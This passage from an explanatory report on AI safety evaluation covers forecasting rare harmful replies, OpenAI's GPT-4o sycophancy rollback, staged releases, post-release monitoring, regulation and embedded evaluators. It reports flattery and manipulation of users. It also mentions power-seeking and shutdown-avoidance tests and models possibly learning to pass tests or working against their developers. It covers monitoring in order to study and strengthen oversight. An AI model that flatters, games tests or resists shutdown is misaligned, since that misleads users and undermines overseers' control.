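A more realistic test counts any reply with usable instructions, not just one fixed answer. This requires generating many replies to each query, so the researchers tried it on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time. They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the system prompts varied and nobody was trying to misuse the model. Their forecasts of the highest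 probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the small test had made the model more likely than not to choose that option, which is when a developer needs a forecast.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. So it does not cover attackers who study the model's refusals to improve their next attempt, or users who find a new purpose for the model. The largest tests covered only 500,000 queries, drawn with repeats from the 100,000 written for each substance. Jones and colleagues think the line can be extended to billions of queries, but they haven't shown that it stays straight that far.

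Other researchers estimate small probabilities with importance sampling, which makes the harmful reply more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a version of the model without safety training gives a certain harmful reply 10% of the time, and the real model is 100,000 times less likely to give it. A hundred replies from the unsafe version will include about ten harmful ones. Each is given a weight of 1/100,000, so the weights add up to 10/100,000. Dividing by the hundred replies gives an estimate of one in a million. Estimating this directly from the real model would take millions of replies.

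Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use unsafe versions of a model in this way. A related method blends the predictions of the real model and a less safe one. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report that this method needed 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to estimate rare faults in Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. These methods reduce the computation needed to measure how a model responds to given messages, but the developer still has to know which messages users will send.

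### What the simulation leaves out

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only some uses of OpenAI's models. They exclude business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface, Codex, Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, and OpenAI also automatically removed identifying details from the conversations it used. But people may well ask different things in a Temporary Chat than in one that OpenAI keeps and learns from. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 therefore applies to the included conversations and may be wrong for the rest.

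The graders are a less visible weakness. The same graders score the simulated and the real replies, so any fault they miss is missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome. If a grader catches only half of all cases and finds 10 per 100,000 both before and after release, the forecast looks perfect although the true rate is 20 per 100,000. The graders are also OpenAI models judging other OpenAI models. Having people check a random sample of replies, including some that the graders passed, would show how much the graders miss. OpenAI says it validated these graders for earlier system cards, but accurate forecasts are not further evidence that the graders are right.

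Old conversations also lack the requests that people make only because a new model can do more. If GPT-5.2's users had learned that it couldn't run a company's accounts, few would have asked it to, and a simulation based on their messages would reveal little about how a more capable model would handle the money. The GPT-5 releases were a fairly easy case because they came within months of each other and people used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

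Deliberate misuse causes a similar problem. Past conversations include attacks that people wrote for the old model, and the new model may resist those but be vulnerable to others that nobody has tried yet. A few determined attackers can also do serious harm without noticeably changing the average rate. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as an addition to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

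No outside group appears to have replicated the main results, and none could fully do so yet, because OpenAI holds the conversations and the outcomes. The company could let outsiders check more of the work without publishing anyone's messages. It could file every forecast before the release, as it did on 6 March, and give an independent auditor secure access to a sample of simulated and real replies, which the auditor could score with its own graders.

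## How are results checked after release, and who requires it?

A forecast made before release covers only the faults that the developer thought to measure or happened to find. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. None of OpenAI's tests were designed to detect flattery.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) in check. Besides praising people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

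The update did well on most of the checks OpenAI ran before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users (A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

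A bigger user trial would not have helped. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so sycophancy can look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval.

OpenAI weighed these good results against a few testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it now calls wrong. The impressions were vague, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style, so it would have been hard to block the release on that basis alone. But a doubt like this is a good reason to write a new test. A few hundred prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan would probably have exposed the problem.

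The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and user feedback. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

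OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. Its researchers had already been studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the process did not yet include that work. The company also promised to treat faults such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good, and to announce small updates and their known limitations.

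Developers now routinely check for sycophancy. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included an offline test for it and a first measurement on live traffic. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 also covered flattery. A repeat of GPT-4o's sycophancy would be much easier to catch, but a new kind of fault could still reach users undetected in the same way.

### Releasing in stages

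In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If OpenAI had limited the faulty update to 1% of them that weekend, it would have reached about 5 million people. OpenAI later promised, among other steps, an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some new versions and comment on them before release.

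If developers first release a model to a hundredth of its users, they will receive roughly a hundredth of the complaints, so they can't rely on complaints alone. They also need to repeat their earlier measurements on production traffic, using the same graders.

A staged release needs more traffic to detect a rare fault than a common one. Suppose 2% of the old version's replies flatter the user, compared with 3% of the new version's. Grading about 3,800 replies from each version gives an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 2 and 3 per 100,000, the same chance requires about 3.9 million replies from each. A small first stage is therefore enough to catch common faults, but rare ones may not show up until after full release.

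A staged release can also avoid the week-to-week variation that complicated OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4. If the developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version during the same week, seasonal changes affect both versions alike.

### Studying usage while protecting privacy

Repeating a measurement on production traffic requires a person or software to read what users wrote. Developers can limit the intrusion by having a model label the conversations, so that staff see only the totals.

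Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives an example based on 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, about 5.75% of conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. About 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002%.

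The last figure is rough. Even if every conversation in the sample was American, 0.002% is only five conversations, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0006% to 0.005%. These figures also describe only what people asked for, so Anthropic would have to grade the replies too to find out whether Claude behaved well.

Business customers often don't want the developer to keep their conversations at all. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that some monitoring is necessary because attackers have used stolen customer credentials, and this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic.

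Anthropic began rolling out its solution, the customer-held data system mentioned earlier, in late November 2026. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers hold the encryption keys to 30 days of stored prompts and replies, which Anthropic's software occasionally scans for signs of sophisticated attacks. If the software finds something, the customer gets the details and decides what to do, while Anthropic learns only that there was an alert.

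This seems a reasonable compromise for detecting misuse, but it makes other checks harder. Anthropic can't read these conversations, so it can't measure how often its model flatters users or invents facts in them unless customers agree to share them or run the graders themselves. OpenAI is testing a stricter arrangement that would hide prompts and replies from the company even during processing. As more business use moves into such systems, the conversations developers can still study will become less representative of how people use the model.

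Incident reports can partly fill this gap, because a customer who sees a serious fault can report it without handing over all its data. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often incidents occur, because nobody knows how many go unreported. The count can also vary with who does the counting. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A public record of incidents with agreed definitions would make that allegation much easier to check.

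### When the system changes after the test

Test results describe the system as it was when tested, and any later update can make them out of date. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. The sycophancy case also shows why developers need to test the final combination of changes, since testing each change separately had revealed no problems.

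Changes outside the model, such as a new system prompt or tool, are also a reason to test again. Memory can change behaviour too, by letting a chatbot use what it learned about a person in earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. An evaluator who starts every test with an empty memory would miss this effect.

After an update, evaluators should rerun the same test under the same conditions, which is harder for agents than for chatbots. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes tested whether agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some of the original benchmarks used a language model to imitate the agents' tools, but its outputs varied between runs, so the institutes wrote simulated tools by hand. These tools made the results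 more consistent and prevented real-world accidents, but they also made the tests somewhat less realistic. Evaluators can rerun such tests to detect whether an update changed the agent, but the developer still has to check real use to find out what the agent does with real tools.

Current commercial models do not normally change their parameters while people use them. Continual learning, in which the parameters do change during use, would make a model much harder to evaluate. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' corrections. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason for their request. If the assistant learns that objections usually come from legitimate users, it may gradually refuse less, even if no one attacks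 it. It could also learn about software vulnerabilities from security researchers, so its original capability test results would no longer be accurate either.

Frequent testing doesn't automatically solve this, because slow drift is easy to miss when each result is compared only with the previous one. Suppose an assistant refuses 98% of harmful requests at release, and its refusal rate falls by half a percentage point each week. In a weekly test with 1,000 prompts, each drop would be too small to distinguish from chance, since half a point is less than one standard error of the difference. After 26 weeks, the refusal rate would be 85%. Evaluators who compared each result with the original one would notice the drop within about a month.

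The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds" of this kind, which would trigger a new evaluation when a system has changed too much from the version evaluators tested. It also proposes detailed logs of what the system learned, and an architecture that separates the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safety. However, a system that learns from every interaction may also learn from constant testing how to pass the tests. The proposals are at an early stage, and the initiative does not expect leading models to learn continually at scale soon.

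### Checking an earlier judgement about risk

Developers also make judgements about risk that later evidence can confirm or contradict. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in July. The company did not believe AI had sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one, a threshold at which it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place.

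In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated after 11 weeks with Anthropic's data that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

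If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast (range about 1.2 to 2.6). The threshold of 2 is well inside this range, so METR's word "plausible" seems right. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises Anthropic for deciding in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold either. He acknowledges that METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though one with fairly similar capabilities.

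The threshold is of limited use as a warning if experts with access to the company's data can't tell whether it has been crossed. Anthropic could make it more useful by stating in advance what measurement would count as crossing it, and by acting before the central estimate reaches 2.

### What the rules require

**The European Union** has binding rules. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

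Providers that sign the voluntary code of practice commit, under its Safety & Security Chapter, to rigorous evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They also commit to monitoring their models after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, reporting channels and privacy-preserving logs. Providers that do not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

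Signatories must update their risk assessment when they have reason to think it no longer holds. The chapter's examples include new tools, changes in how people use the model, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations. A signatory that learned its test questions had leaked, or that its model behaved differently in production, would therefore have reason to revise its assessment. Signatories must also file initial reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

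These provisions address most of the problems with one-off testing, but terms such as "appropriate" leave a lot to interpretation. For example, appropriate access for outside evaluators could mean sending questions to a model or examining its parameters.

**In the United States**, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has published guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, first as a draft in January 2026. It recommends practices that make results more valid and reproducible. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a paper to which CAISI, the UK's AISI and other evaluators contributed. The paper covers how to build tools that search agents' logs for faults, from preparing the data to checking the tool's results. Developers don't have to follow the NIST guidance or the paper, but voluntary guidance can still have an effect if customers ask for it in their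 contracts.

A company can abandon or reinterpret a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. A legal audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois' SB 315, is meant to prevent this. Its value depends on what the auditor may examine and publish, and companies and evaluators spent much of the autumn of 2026 negotiating those terms.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to using independent auditors or evaluators.

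An embedded evaluator can investigate things that an outside test would miss, such as how training produced a fault or whether staff ignored a warning. The companies have embedded evaluators in different ways.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less favorable terms; SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

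OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' intentions | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say |
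| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects had just begun by December. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month project with a team of six, so the work will run into 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see the models' full written reasoning and many old test transcripts, but Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff and any request for more access, and Transluce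 will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

Critics think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule is likely to discourage employees from raising the concerns the company would least like to hear. METR had proposed private staff interviews for all such evaluations.

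OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. Both points are fair. Transluce's review is especially useful because checking OpenAI's tests might reveal the next missing test before users do. But the review is a limited project with selected material, and Altman had promised much more.

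### Independence, confidentiality and privacy

An evaluator that depends on a company for money has a reason to go easy on it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing and equipment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This rule is sensible, but even a nonprofit that takes no money needs the company's goodwill to be invited back.

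Companies have real reasons to keep some evidence confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Sharing it with more organisations also gives attackers more targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses.

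When evidence is confidential, readers have to trust the evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk despite Anthropic's redactions. But much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is the wrong basis for safety standards. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have little to verify yet, and the field needs open evidence to develop better methods. Her argument is strongest for results and methods, which companies can often publish without revealing how to build a model. Where they can't, evaluators should at least be able to say what is missing and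 how much their conclusions depend on it, as METR did. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps if the committee is willing to act against the company's commercial interests.

User privacy also limits outside checks. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use. Neither arrangement lets outsiders check whether a released model behaves with ordinary users as the tests predicted, which was the question in the GPT-4o case.

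Outsiders could check results after release without reading anyone's messages. An evaluator could write the grading instructions, choose the sampling method and have the company run the grader on its own servers and share only the totals. To check that the company had run it properly, the evaluator could add invented conversations with known faults to the sample and see whether the grader counted those faults. Customers who hold their own data could run the same grader and report a total.
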